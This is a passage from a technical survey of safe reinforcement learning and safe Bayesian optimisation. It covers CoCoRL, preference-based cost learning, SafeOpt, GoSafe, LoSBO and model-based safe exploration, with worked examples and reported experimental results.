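The estimated hull is thus a certified set for limits looser by ε. The engineer cannot compensate by tightening the true limits, because nobody knows them. Lindner and colleagues describe a stricter alternative, the guaranteed hull, which keeps only the points that lie in the hull for every value of the true feature expectations within their confidence regions. It can be empty when data are scarce, and it requires heavy computation in more than three dimensions.

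Many real datasets contain one trip per driver, which is far too little to estimate the driver's average. One can instead assume that each recorded trip was within the limits, which makes the hull of the trips' feature totals safe without any estimation. But a trip without a crash does not establish that the driver is safe, because someone who crashes on one trip in 50 will produce a crash-free recording 98% of the time.

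### Why inferring a reward can be unsafe

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an older way to learn from demonstrations, looks for a reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal. A team could then train a new policy on this reward without cost limits. Lindner and colleagues prove that this policy can be unsafe even when the demonstrator is perfect.

For example, the warehouse robot's best safe policy takes the fast route on one trip in six. A reward can make this mixture optimal only if both routes earn the same, because otherwise the robot would do better by always taking the more rewarding one. But then always taking the fast route is also optimal, and that policy collides on 20% of trips, above the 5% limit.

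Learning a penalty to add to each new task's reward does not solve the problem. If a slow trip earns 1 and a fast trip earns 3, a penalty of 2 on the fast route makes the two equal. If a later task pays 6 for a fast trip, the penalty would have to be 5. With the old penalty, the robot would take the fast route every time. With a cost limit, the robot correctly takes one fast trip in six on both tasks.

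### Gridworld and driving experiments

Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with three versions of IRL. One averages the rewards inferred from the separate demonstrations, one infers those rewards together with a shared penalty, and one is given the demonstrators' true rewards and learns a shared penalty. They also compared it with an idealised form of imitation, which stores the demonstrators' exact policies and picks the one that earns the most reward on the new task.

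The first tests used 10 × 10 grids with 20 goal cells, 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited amount, and four cost limits. Over 100 random grids, CoCoRL consistently produced safe policies, and their return approached the best possible for a safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew. None of the IRL methods learned safe policies. Imitation matched CoCoRL on the same grid, even with new goals, but became unsafe when 20% of the agent's moves were random in the demonstrations and none were in the test.

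CoCoRL still worked after this change because its limits apply to feature totals. A given total has the same cost even when the agent's actions have different effects, so CoCoRL can search for a new policy whose totals stay inside the old hull. Imitation copies the demonstrated actions, which led to different totals after the change.

The driving tests used a simulated four-way intersection. The car could be over the speed limit in at most 20% of steps, too close to another car in 20%, off the road in 10% and in a collision in 5%. The demonstrations came from simulated drivers with different goals and preferences. In one test, all the demonstrators turned left or right and the new task was to go straight. In a second test, the other cars drove defensively in the demonstrations and aggressively during evaluation.

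CoCoRL was safe in every setting over five random seeds, and it earned high returns after about 200 demonstrations. The IRL policies mostly avoided crashes, because crashes also lowered their reward, but they broke the limits on speed and distance to other cars when these conflicted with earning reward. Imitation learning did better than CoCoRL on the original task, but its policies could not go straight if the demonstrations contained only turns, and they were unsafe among aggressive drivers.

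Two choices made the driving problem easier. First, Lindner and colleagues gave CoCoRL only the four features that appear in the limits. They left out five others, such as velocity and heading, so it did not have to learn that these were harmless. Second, they relied on a default controller, which they already knew to be safe, whenever the search found no policy inside the hull, as sometimes happened when the hull was small. This controller waits in front of the intersection and earns no reward.

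Other methods infer a set of forbidden states instead of limits on averages, and their results may not carry over to a new environment. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that a common form of this approach recovers the states from which failure is inevitable for the demonstrator, not the states that are failures in themselves. Safe demonstrations cannot separate the two, because a safe driver enters neither. The car in the earlier braking example needs 25 metres to stop. A truck with half the braking power needs 50 metres, so a truck following a rule learned from the car would brake too late. For a vehicle with better brakes, the same rule would forbid states that are safe.

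### Unsafe demonstrations, unsuitable features and many dimensions

CoCoRL does not guard against unsafe demonstrations. If a fourth driver in the earlier example had feature expectations of (7,1), the hull would expand to include (5,1.5), which violates the first limit. No one could detect the mistake from the demonstrations alone, because the limits are unknown.

The choice of features matters just as much. Suppose the only feature is average speed, and one demonstrator drives at a steady 50 and another at a steady 60 where the limit is 70. A policy that spends half its time at 30 and half at 80 averages 55, so it is inside the hull. A feature that records whether the car is above 70 would exclude this policy, but an engineer would already need to know most of the rule to write that feature.

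Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, represent the constraint with a neural network instead of linear costs, but they need to know the reward and assume that the demonstrators are at least locally optimal. Their method, CF-KKT, first learns a model of how the system moves from the demonstrations. It then makes small random changes to a demonstrator's actions and predicts the results. If a changed version would have received more reward, the method treats it as unsafe, because an optimal demonstrator would otherwise have done it. The network learns to separate these predicted trajectories from the real ones, so nobody has to carry out an unsafe one.

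The inference is provably correct if the demonstrator is globally optimal and the predictions are exact. Zhang and colleagues do not expect either condition to hold exactly in practice, and in their experiments CF-KKT reduced violations without eliminating them. In four simulated mazes, they compared it with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from trajectories that may be unsafe. The share of time spent in forbidden areas was 14% to 21% with ICSDICE and 4% to 9% with CF-KKT. It was 0% to 6% even for a planner with the true map, because the controller sometimes cut corners. On five simulated robots, violations fell by 35% to 97%. For one version of the four-legged Ant, the average fell from 87.5 to 2.8 unsafe steps per thousand.

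When the engineer knows the form of the constraint, far less data may be enough. Zhang and colleagues used a single demonstration to estimate how far back along a track a robot was allowed to go. The true boundary was −3, and they estimated −2.98 for a robot called HalfCheetah and −2.05 for a version of Ant. The Ant estimate is poor but cautious, because it makes the permitted area smaller. ICSDICE put Ant's boundary at −3.99, which would allow the robot into the forbidden area.

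High dimensions are a problem for computation as well as for data. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, note that CoCoRL's algorithm for building the hull takes time on the order of N^⌊m/2⌋ for N points in m dimensions. For 200 demonstrations and 20 features, that is about 10²³ operations, and the internal representations of language models have far more than 20 dimensions.

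Chen and colleagues therefore train an approximate polytope, a region bounded by a fixed number of flat sides. They learn both the polytope and the features from text that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Before the language model writes each word, their system checks the model's internal state and, if it is outside the polytope, moves it back with as small a change as possible. On three open models, this reduced the success of attacks designed to elicit harmful answers without lowering the models' scores on a general knowledge test. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), which builds on this work, found that its own training settled on just two flat sides.

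CoCoRL's proof does not apply to the trained polytope, though, because it is a classifier. It labelled between 84% and 91% of test examples correctly, depending on the model, compared with between 88% and 97% for an ordinary neural network. Beuret (2025), who used the same technique for surgical robots, writes that the approximation loses all the theoretical guarantees. The technique also requires unsafe examples, which hospitals do not want to collect.

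### Learning limits from comparisons

For these reasons, Beuret's default is to ask surgeons which of two recorded trajectories is safer. A surgeon can compare two safe operations, so nobody has to produce an unsafe one. The usual way to learn a cost from such answers is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers trajectory 1 is

1 / (1 + exp(Ĉ₁ − Ĉ₂)),

where Ĉ₁ and Ĉ₂ are the learned costs. As with HC-RLHF's cost model, comparisons alone do not fix the zero point, so many methods also ask people to label each trajectory safe or unsafe, and set the learned limit at zero.

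Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, point out that a learned cost can rank and label every trajectory correctly and still classify an unsafe policy as safe. Suppose the limit is an average cost of 20, and a policy has a cost of 10 on 90% of trajectories and 150 on the rest. Its average is 24, so it is unsafe. A model that assigns −10 to the good trajectories and +50 to the bad ones ranks and labels them all correctly, but the policy's average under this model is −4, which is below the threshold of zero, so the model classifies it as safe. Real costs are often distributed this way because one accident leads to others. For example, a robot that has hit an obstacle is likely to be in danger again soon.

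Their method, PbCRL, trains the model to push the cost of unsafe trajectories above a positive margin instead of just above zero. They tested it on three navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium and measured the true average cost of the trained policies:

| Task | Cost limit | True costs given | Standard comparison model | PbCRL | PbCRL, labels collected beforehand only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 | 22.7 |
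| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 | 37.5 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 | Not reported |

The margin clearly helps, but the last column matters more for anyone who wants to fix the limits before training. The full version of PbCRL has people label new trajectories, some of them unsafe, while the policy trains, and adjusts the margin until the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the labels. Without those new labels, the policies broke the limit on both tasks. Li and colleagues prove that a margin raises the learned cost of unsafe trajectories, but not that the increase is large enough, and they assume that people's answers contain no mistakes.

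People may also consider more than safety when they compare behaviours. A surgeon asked which of two procedures is safer, for example, may partly favour the faster one. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) argues that it is unrealistic to expect people to judge safety and the task separately, and works with preferences that mix an unknown number of objectives.

If all the compared trajectories are safe, the learned cost may also be too low in situations that none of them reached. Beuret trains several cost models on the same comparisons and uses the highest prediction. This makes the policy more cautious where the models disagree, but models trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same way.

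### Fitting a policy to safe data

Another option is to imitate the safe demonstrations without trying to recover the constraints behind them. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) looks for a policy that makes the demonstrations likely. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, also want the new policy to outperform the people or controllers it learned from.

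They begin with a behaviour policy π_b, which is either a hand-written controller with some randomness added or a neural network trained to predict the actions in a safe dataset. They then estimate the long-run value Q(s, a) of each action, with a penalty for moving away from the behaviour policy, much as other methods keep a policy close to an imitation of a trusted person. For a finite list of actions, the resulting policy is

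π(a|s) ∝ π̃_b(a|s) · exp( Q(s, a)/λ ),

where π̃_b is the behaviour policy with a little probability added to every action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

This formula makes unfamiliar actions less likely without forbidding them. Suppose an action never occurs in the safe data and gets a probability of 1% from the added randomness. If its estimated value is 5 higher than the alternatives' and λ = 1, the exponential multiplies its odds by about 148, and the new policy takes it 60% of the time. If the estimate is too high, the safe data can't be used to detect the error, because it contains no examples of the action.

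Lim and colleagues write that the policy fitted in the dataset version "does not strictly guarantee safety during rollouts", because it may give some probability to states outside the data. Fitting can also combine safe actions into an unsafe one. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that predicts one average steering angle will drive straight into the obstacle. CoCoRL can average safely because it averages the totals of whole trajectories, which corresponds to choosing a side at random before setting off.

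Lim and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake and on CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole. On Frozen Lake, it learned faster and more consistently than standard Q-learning did from the same safe behaviour. On CartPole with a finite list of actions, it reached the best possible performance from a mediocre behaviour policy, while most of the other methods failed or were unstable. They measured safety by how far the pole tilted, and at the highest return their method kept it closest to upright. When the actions were continuous and the behaviour policy had to be fitted to a dataset, the learned policies were overcautious and earned low returns, which they attribute to errors in the fitted behaviour policy.

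## Enlarging a set of safe controller settings by trial on a machine

Fixed logs and demonstrations contain too little evidence to certify many safe policies. An engineer who can run the machine can collect more evidence, as long as each new trial is safe. SafeOpt (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) collects evidence this way for controllers with a few adjustable numbers, such as how strongly a robot arm reacts to an error in its position. Each choice of these numbers, called a setting, is one policy. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) lists applications of SafeOpt and its variants in robot control and deep brain stimulation.

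Let f(x) be the safety margin of setting x, so that x is safe if f(x) ≥ 0. If safety means a limit on expected cost, the margin is the limit minus the expected cost. The original SafeOpt uses one function to measure both safety and performance, and later versions allow a separate function for each.

### Certifying settings from a slope bound

Suppose a controller has one adjustable number, x, and a noise-free trial at x = 3 measures a safety margin of 1.0. The engineer believes the margin changes by at most 2 per unit of x, a limit called a Lipschitz bound. The margin at any other setting is then at least 1.0 − 2|x − 3|, which certifies every setting within 0.5 of x = 3 as safe. If the true bound is 4, the trial justifies only settings within 0.25 of x = 3. The margin at x = 3.5 could then be as low as −1.0, and up to half of the interval the engineer certified could be unsafe.

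New trials extend the interval. Suppose the margin falls by 1 per unit to the right of 3, reaching zero at x = 4. With a slope bound of 2, a trial at 3.5 gives a margin of 0.5 and extends the certified interval to 3.75. A trial at 3.75 gives a margin of 0.25 and extends it to 3.875. Each trial at the edge extends the interval by half the remaining distance to 4, so the interval approaches 4 without passing it. With a more cautious slope bound of 4, each trial would extend it by only a quarter of the remaining distance.

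### Gaussian processes and the norm bound

Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process to them, which is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any list of settings have a joint normal distribution. The engineer chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which sets how strongly the margins at two settings are correlated. The correlation is usually close to 1 for similar settings and fades over a distance set by the length scale. Given the measurements, the model produces an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting, including untried ones. The lower and upper confidence bounds are μ(x) − βσ(x) and μ(x) + βσ(x).

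For example, suppose the standard deviation is 1 before any trial, and a noise-free trial then measures a margin of 1.0. At a setting whose correlation with the tested one is 0.9, the estimate is 0.9 and the standard deviation is √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44. The lower bound is about 0.03 if β = 2, just enough to certify the setting, but about −3.5 if β = 10. For the most common bell-shaped kernel, this trial certifies settings up to 0.47 length scales away if β = 2, but only up to 0.10 if β = 10.

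The multiplier β has to be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true margin lies between the bounds at every setting and after every trial. A formula that achieves this is

β = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ),

where R limits the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance assumed in the fit, and K is the table of kernel values between the settings tried so far. The second term allows for noise. The first, B, is an upper bound on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that the kernel generates.

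The RKHS norm measures how large a function is and how quickly it varies. If f(x) = Σ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ), its squared norm is Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). A single kernel-shaped bump has a norm equal to its height. Steep changes also require a large norm. A function that rises from 0 to 1 between two settings has a norm of at least 2.3 if their correlation is 0.9, and at least 7.1 if it is 0.99.

### The SafeOpt procedure

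SafeOpt repeats the following steps:

1. Start with one or more settings known to be safe.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to all the measurements and calculate the lower and upper bounds.
3. Certify a new setting x′ if some certified setting x has a lower bound of at least L·|x − x′|, where L is the slope bound.
4. Among the certified settings, list those that could still be the best, and those that could enlarge the set if their margins turned out to be as high as their upper bounds.
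5. On the machine, try the listed setting with the widest gap between its bounds. Then return to step 2.

Some popular versions omit the slope bound and certify any setting whose own lower bound is at least zero.

If B, L and the assumptions about the kernel and noise are correct, then with probability at least 1 − δ every certified setting is safe, whether or not the machine has tried it. This guarantee also covers the settings SafeOpt tries while collecting data. The confidence bounds hold for all settings and all rounds at once, so SafeOpt can use the same measurements to choose settings and to certify them.

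### Crossing gaps between safe regions

SafeOpt can certify a new setting only if a certified setting is nearby, so it cannot cross a band of unsafe settings. If the safe settings run from 2 to 4 and from 6 to 8, SafeOpt never gets past 4 when it starts at 3, even if the best setting is 7.

Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, cross such gaps by relying on the fact that a robot rarely fails the moment it starts running a bad controller. Software can monitor its state and switch to a backup controller in time. To learn which backups work where, GoSafe certifies pairs, each made up of a setting and a starting state. It has three stages:

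1. Run SafeOpt from the robot's normal starting state.
2. Explore other starting states, using only certified pairs. This shows which settings can serve as backups, and from which states.
3. Try uncertified settings from states that have a backup. If the robot reaches the edge of the region where backups work, switch to one. If the trial finishes without a switch, certify the new pair and return to the first stage to explore around it.

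An interrupted trial does not prove that the setting is unsafe, so GoSafe may try it again once the region with backups has grown.

Baumann and colleagues prove that GoSafe has the same kind of safety guarantee as SafeOpt. GoSafe also finds the best setting overall if that setting keeps the robot inside the region for which the algorithm can learn backups. One completed trial is enough to certify a setting and starting state as a pair because the proof assumes that together they fully determine the robot's motion. On a machine with random disturbances, one safe trial would not prove that the next will be safe.

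In a test on a Furuta pendulum, a motor-driven horizontal arm with a pole that the controller has to keep upright, GoSafe tuned two of the controller's parameters. It ran 20 trials in its first stage and 100 in its second before searching for other safe regions. It interrupted most of the trials in this search, but eventually found a second region with a slightly better controller. The pole never dropped in several runs of the whole procedure. A method that discourages unsafe trials without forbidding them found a similar controller after 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and after 18 trials with 7 failures in another.

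GoSafe therefore needed many more trials to avoid failures. But the experiment does not test the theorem, because the researchers set β to 3 instead of calculating it.

### The dispute over the norm bound

Practitioners usually set β by hand. Fiedler and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, every earlier implementation of a SafeOpt-type algorithm used a rule of thumb, often a constant of 2, 3 or 4, and that doing so invalidates the guarantee. Newer formulas, like the one above, make it practical to calculate β, but they still require B.

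Fiedler and colleagues argue that nobody can yet derive B from ordinary engineering knowledge. Mathematicians have several expressions for the norm. One treats it as a kind of energy that penalises high frequencies. This helps explain what the norm measures, but an engineer who knows a robot's masses, torque limits and response times cannot calculate B from them. Other expressions use the function's exact values at a finite number of points, but the engineer has only noisy measurements, and such calculations generally give lower bounds. In the example above, margins of 0 and 1 at two settings imply that the norm is at least 2.3. They give no upper bound, because the function could rise and fall any number of times between the two settings.

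The engineer cannot find B by trial and error either, because even the first trial has to be safe. A very large guess makes the confidence bounds so wide that the algorithm can certify no new settings as safe. B is also so abstract that it is hard to tell whether a guess is large.

To show what happens when B is wrong, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and ran each algorithm 10,000 times on each function. The versions of SafeOpt that used B were allowed a failure probability of up to 1%. LoSBO is their alternative to SafeOpt. In the table, performance is 0% at the safety threshold and 100% at the best possible setting.

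| Algorithm | Runs with an unsafe trial, all functions | Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

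With B = 2.5, fewer than 1% of runs overall were unsafe. But the guarantee should hold for every function, since an engineer may have only one machine. On the worst function, the rate of unsafe runs was 13 times the permitted rate. The correct value of B prevented all violations but left SafeOpt unable to start in 30% of runs. Doubling B as a precaution raised this to 68%.

A wrong kernel can also break the guarantee. With the correct norm but a length scale four times too long, SafeOpt again tried unsafe settings. The size of the effect is unclear, because the paper reports violations in 12.57% of all runs but only 9.43% of runs on the worst function, and these figures cannot both be right.

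### Using slope and noise bounds instead

LoSBO certifies settings using only a slope bound L and a noise bound E. After measuring a margin of y at setting x, it certifies every setting x′ for which

y − E − L·|x − x′| ≥ 0.

The true margin at x is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L·|x − x′| between x and x′, so x′ is certain to be safe if both bounds are correct. In the earlier example, with a slope bound of 2 and noise of up to 0.2, the certified distance falls from 0.5 to 0.4. LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to choose which certified setting to try next, so a poor kernel or a poor value of β can waste trials without making them unsafe.

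*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a shorter account for control engineers, suggests deriving the slope bound from physics or an accurate simulation, because estimating it on the machine would require trials that already have to be safe. In the experiment, LoSBO and SafeOpt both used a slope bound 10% above the value calculated from the true function, so LoSBO's perfect record does not show how well engineers can choose this number. There is also no proof that LoSBO will eventually find the best setting it could safely reach.

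LoSBO's noise bound limits its use in reinforcement learning. In the warehouse example, a trip either ends in a collision or does not, so its cost can differ from the expected cost by almost 1, while the cost limit is only 0.05. LoSBO could not certify a setting as safe from a single trip. Averaging many trips would not help, because the worst-case error of the average is just as large. LoSBO is better suited to machines that behave almost identically on every trial.

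### Estimating the norm from data

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) object that the slope and noise bounds are usually unknown too, and that estimating a slope bound is about as difficult as estimating the norm. Their algorithm estimates the norm after each trial. It generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements and calculates their norms. It then discards up to about 8% of the norms, starting with the largest, and sets B to the largest that remains. A neural network also estimates the norm, and its estimate can raise B but not lower it.

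The theorem assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. If so, B is large enough with at least 90% probability, at 99% confidence. But the researchers choose how to generate the random functions, and the real machine's function may not resemble them. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior belief about the unknown function. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), which presented an earlier version of the method, assumed that the average norm of the random functions is at least as large as the true norm.

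The safety guarantee is also weaker than that of SafeOpt with a correct B. With δ = 0.01, all trials are safe with probability at least 0.90 × 0.99, or about 89%, rather than 99%.

The algorithm underestimated the norm for only two of 200 test functions. These functions were random sums of kernels, so the test is biased in favour of the assumption.

The 2025 method also estimates a separate norm for the neighbourhood of each trial, because a function can be smooth among safe settings and change abruptly outside them. A tiny change in a setting can have a large effect on safety. For example, if a controller multiplies an error by 0.9999 at every step, the error slowly shrinks towards zero, but with a multiplier of 1.0001 it grows without limit. A single norm or slope bound for all settings has to allow for such changes everywhere.

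Tokmak and colleagues tested the method on six simulated machines, including a lunar lander and the four-legged Ant. They trained a neural policy for each machine, changed the simulator (for example, by adding wind), and then tuned a constant offset for each of the policy's actions, which came to between one and eight offsets per machine. Their method improved the reward on all six machines without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt often broke the safety limit when B was small and usually made little progress when B was large. On a real Furuta pendulum, the new method substantially improved the controller in 30 trials, all safe.

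### Allowing a limited number of violations

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) makes no assumption about the norm or slope of the safety function, but in return it allows some unsafe trials. The engineer chooses α, the largest acceptable fraction of unsafe trials. The algorithm adjusts β using a score that rises after each unsafe trial and falls slightly after each safe one. A score of 0.5 gives β ≈ 0.67, and a score of 0.95 gives β ≈ 1.96. At a score of 1 or more, β is infinite, so the algorithm can use only the settings known to be safe at the start. Trials of these settings lower the score again.

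If each trial reveals exactly whether the setting was safe, at most a fraction α of the trials will be unsafe. With noisy measurements, this limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the engineer knows a bound on how often large errors occur. The algorithm still needs a safe setting to start from.

With α = 5%, up to five of 100 trials may be unsafe, so the guarantee is no use if a single crash would destroy the robot. The guarantee also applies only to settings tried on the machine. The algorithm therefore chooses from a set that is not certified and may contain many unsafe settings.

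### From a few settings to neural networks

SafeOpt and LoSBO search a grid of controller settings, which becomes impractical with more than about three parameters. Fiedler and colleagues also give a version of LoSBO that needs no grid, but they intend it for a moderate number of parameters, and a neural network can have many thousands of weights.

For policies of that size, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, limit each training step instead of mapping a safe region. Let θ be the policy's weights, V₀(θ) the negative of its expected return, and V₁(θ) its expected cost minus the cost limit, so that the policy is safe if V₁(θ) ≤ 0. Each update adds hξ to the weights, where h is the step size. The direction ξ is the one closest to −∇V₀(θ), the direction of steepest improvement in return, that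 satisfies

a·V₁(θ) + ∇V₁(θ)·ξ + (b/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0,

where a and b are positive constants. If the gradient of V₁ changes at a rate of at most M, then

V₁(θ + hξ) ≤ V₁(θ) + h∇V₁(θ)·ξ + (Mh²/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ (1 − ah)·V₁(θ),

provided that h is at most b/M. If ah is also at most 1, a safe policy always leads to another safe policy. For example, suppose the cost limit is 5%, the current policy's expected cost is 3%, and ah = 0.1. The next policy may use a tenth of the remaining two percentage points, so its cost is at most 3.2%.

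In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the costs and gradients from trajectories. The 2025 paper calculates how many trajectories are enough for an update to keep a safe policy safe with a chosen probability. Its proof requires unbiased estimates, which popular training algorithms such as PPO do not provide. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to biased estimates. If training starts from a safe policy, then with high probability no later policy exceeds the limit by more than an amount that depends on the bias and the sampling error. An engineer who knew this amount could tighten the limit by that much in advance.

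For a network with 100,000 weights, 1,000 updates and 95% overall confidence, the theorem requires about 450 million trajectories per update to reach a sampling error of 0.1, even if no component of a gradient estimate exceeds 1.

Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation and ran them, without further training, on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone. The humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl under limits on its posture, such as keeping its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground when squatting. In simulation, the humanoid broke the walking limits much less often with this method than with ordinary PPO, and eventually earned a similar reward. On squatting, the method was safer than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two established methods for constrained training. PPO with a penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well, but only with a suitable penalty weight,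 which is hard to choose in advance.

The drone had to reach changing targets while avoiding obstacles, some of which moved towards it. In simulation, its policy had a low rate of violations throughout training and earned about as much reward as PPO. The real drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside the arena.

These results support the training method but do not confirm the guarantee. Mestres and colleagues state that the experiments did not meet the theorem's conditions on the number of trajectories and the step size, and that they have no tight estimate of the bias. Since all the training took place in simulation, the theorem also does not account for differences between the real and simulated robots.

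Even when its conditions hold, the theorem certifies a sequence of policies, not a region of safe weights. An engineer could deploy any of these policies, but a policy whose weights lie between those of two policies in the sequence isn't guaranteed to be safe. For a new task, the engineer would have to train again, starting from one of the certified policies.

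## Enlarging the set with a learned model of the environment

A safe trial of one controller setting provides little information about a very different setting. A model of the environment can predict the cost of a policy that nobody has run, so data collected under one policy can help certify that another is safe.

### Plausible models

Data never determine the model exactly. After n updates, many models remain plausible because their predictions agree with the measurements to within statistical error. Call the set of these models F_n, and let J_c(π, f) be the expected cost of policy π if model f is correct. The pessimistic set contains every policy whose expected cost J_c(π, f) is within the limit d under all models in F_n, and the optimistic set contains every policy that meets the limit under at least one of them.

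If the true model is in F_n, every policy in the pessimistic set is safe in reality, and every policy that is safe in reality is in the optimistic set. The two sets therefore bracket the true safe set:

Π_pess ⊆ Π_safe ⊆ Π_opt.

If F_n contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ, the pessimistic set is a certified set with failure probability δ.

For example, suppose a delivery robot must cross a floor, and it is uncertain how slippery the floor is. Three models remain plausible, and the probability of a collision must not exceed 0.10.

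| Policy | Good grip | Medium grip | Poor grip | Pessimistic set | Optimistic set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| Slow with test braking | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| Fast | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.12 | No | Yes |
| Very fast | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.30 | No | No |

Fast driving has an average cost of 0.07 over the three models, which is under the limit. But the floor has only one level of grip, and fast driving is unsafe if that level is poor, so the pessimistic set excludes it. If test braking rules out poor grip, the highest cost of fast driving under the remaining models is 0.06, and it becomes certified even though the robot has never driven fast. If the tests instead show that grip is poor, the optimistic set excludes fast driving too.

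In practice there are infinitely many plausible models. A common approach fits one Gaussian process to each state variable and accepts every function that lies between the confidence bounds, so the dispute over those bounds in SafeOpt applies here too. If F_n contains only models that have stayed within the bounds at every update, no model can enter F_n later, so the pessimistic set never shrinks and the optimistic set never grows.

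### Pessimistic actions and optimistic plans

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, study a machine that learns in one continuous run, with nobody to return it to its starting point after each trial. They require more than a limit on expected cost. At every step, and for every possible value of the noise, the state must stay in a permitted region and the control inputs in a permitted range. A policy covers H steps and must end in a known safe set of states, where the machine can remain indefinitely. They define three sets of such policies:

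| Set of policies | Must meet the constraints under | Margin to every constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Every plausible model | None |
| True | The real dynamics | ε |
| Optimistic | At least one plausible model | ε |

The margin ε is needed because a finite amount of data always leaves some error in the model.

To enlarge the pessimistic set, the machine has to visit states where the model is uncertain. Let w(x, u) be the width of the model's confidence interval for the state that follows state x and input u. In each round, the algorithm looks for a policy in the pessimistic set that, under at least one plausible model, would pass through a state and input where w is at least a threshold ε_d. The machine then runs this policy, which is safe because it meets the constraints under every plausible model. The search is optimistic because the policy only has to reach such a state and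 input under one plausible model.

The plan may well fail, because the model behind it is probably wrong. The run is still informative. If the machine follows the planned path closely, it reaches the uncertain place and takes a measurement there. If it strays far from the path, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way. To see why, suppose every prediction were accurate to within ε_c and the noise were at most η. The gap between the planned and actual states after h steps would then be at most

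(ε_c + η) · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(h−1)),

where L limits how much one step can magnify a difference between two states. A larger gap means that at least one prediction was off by more than ε_c. Prajapat and colleagues set ε_d far enough above ε_c that every run yields at least one measurement where the uncertainty was at least ε_c.

Exploration stops when no policy in the pessimistic set can reach a sufficiently uncertain place under any plausible model. This happens after a finite number of rounds, because each round yields a minimum amount of information and the regularity of the dynamics limits how much there is to learn. The number of rounds is at most the largest n for which

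n / (β_n γ_n) ≤ 8H / ( ε_c² · ln(1 + H/σ²) ),

where σ describes the size of the noise, β_n sets the width of the confidence bounds, and γ_n is the most information that n rounds could provide. (H here includes a few extra steps for moving around inside the safe set.)

The main theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the machine never breaks a constraint and exploration ends within this number of rounds. By then, every policy in the connected part of the true set has a counterpart in the pessimistic set. The counterpart may start with a short move inside the safe set to reach the original policy's starting state.

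### How much data this takes

The margin ε cannot be made arbitrarily small if there is noise, because the proof allows for errors that grow at every step. Even with a perfect model and noise of at most 0.001, the formula above allows a gap of about 0.18 after 31 steps if L = 1.1, and about 1.4 if L = 1.2. Vignola and colleagues avoid this exponential growth by assuming that the noise is Gaussian, which lets them compare the distributions of states that two models predict instead of following the worst possible path.

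Prajapat and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For the squared exponential kernel, the bell-shaped one common in Gaussian processes, any algorithm that guarantees a policy within about ε of the best needs at least on the order of

(σ²/ε²) · (ln(B/ε))^(m/2)

samples, where m is the number of state variables and B bounds the norm of the dynamics. Their own method needs about (1/ε²) · (ln(1/ε))^(2m). They describe this as matching the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but those factors can be large. With four state variables, the exponents on the logarithm are 2 and 8. If the logarithm is 5, the corresponding factors are 25 and about 390,000.

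The Matérn kernel allows rougher functions, so it needs more data. With four state variables and a smoothness of 2.5, halving ε multiplies the lower bound by about 12, compared with slightly more than 4 for the squared exponential kernel. The proof of both bounds uses a problem in which the constraints on the state never matter, so the bounds reflect the data needed to learn an unknown function but not any extra data needed to learn it safely.

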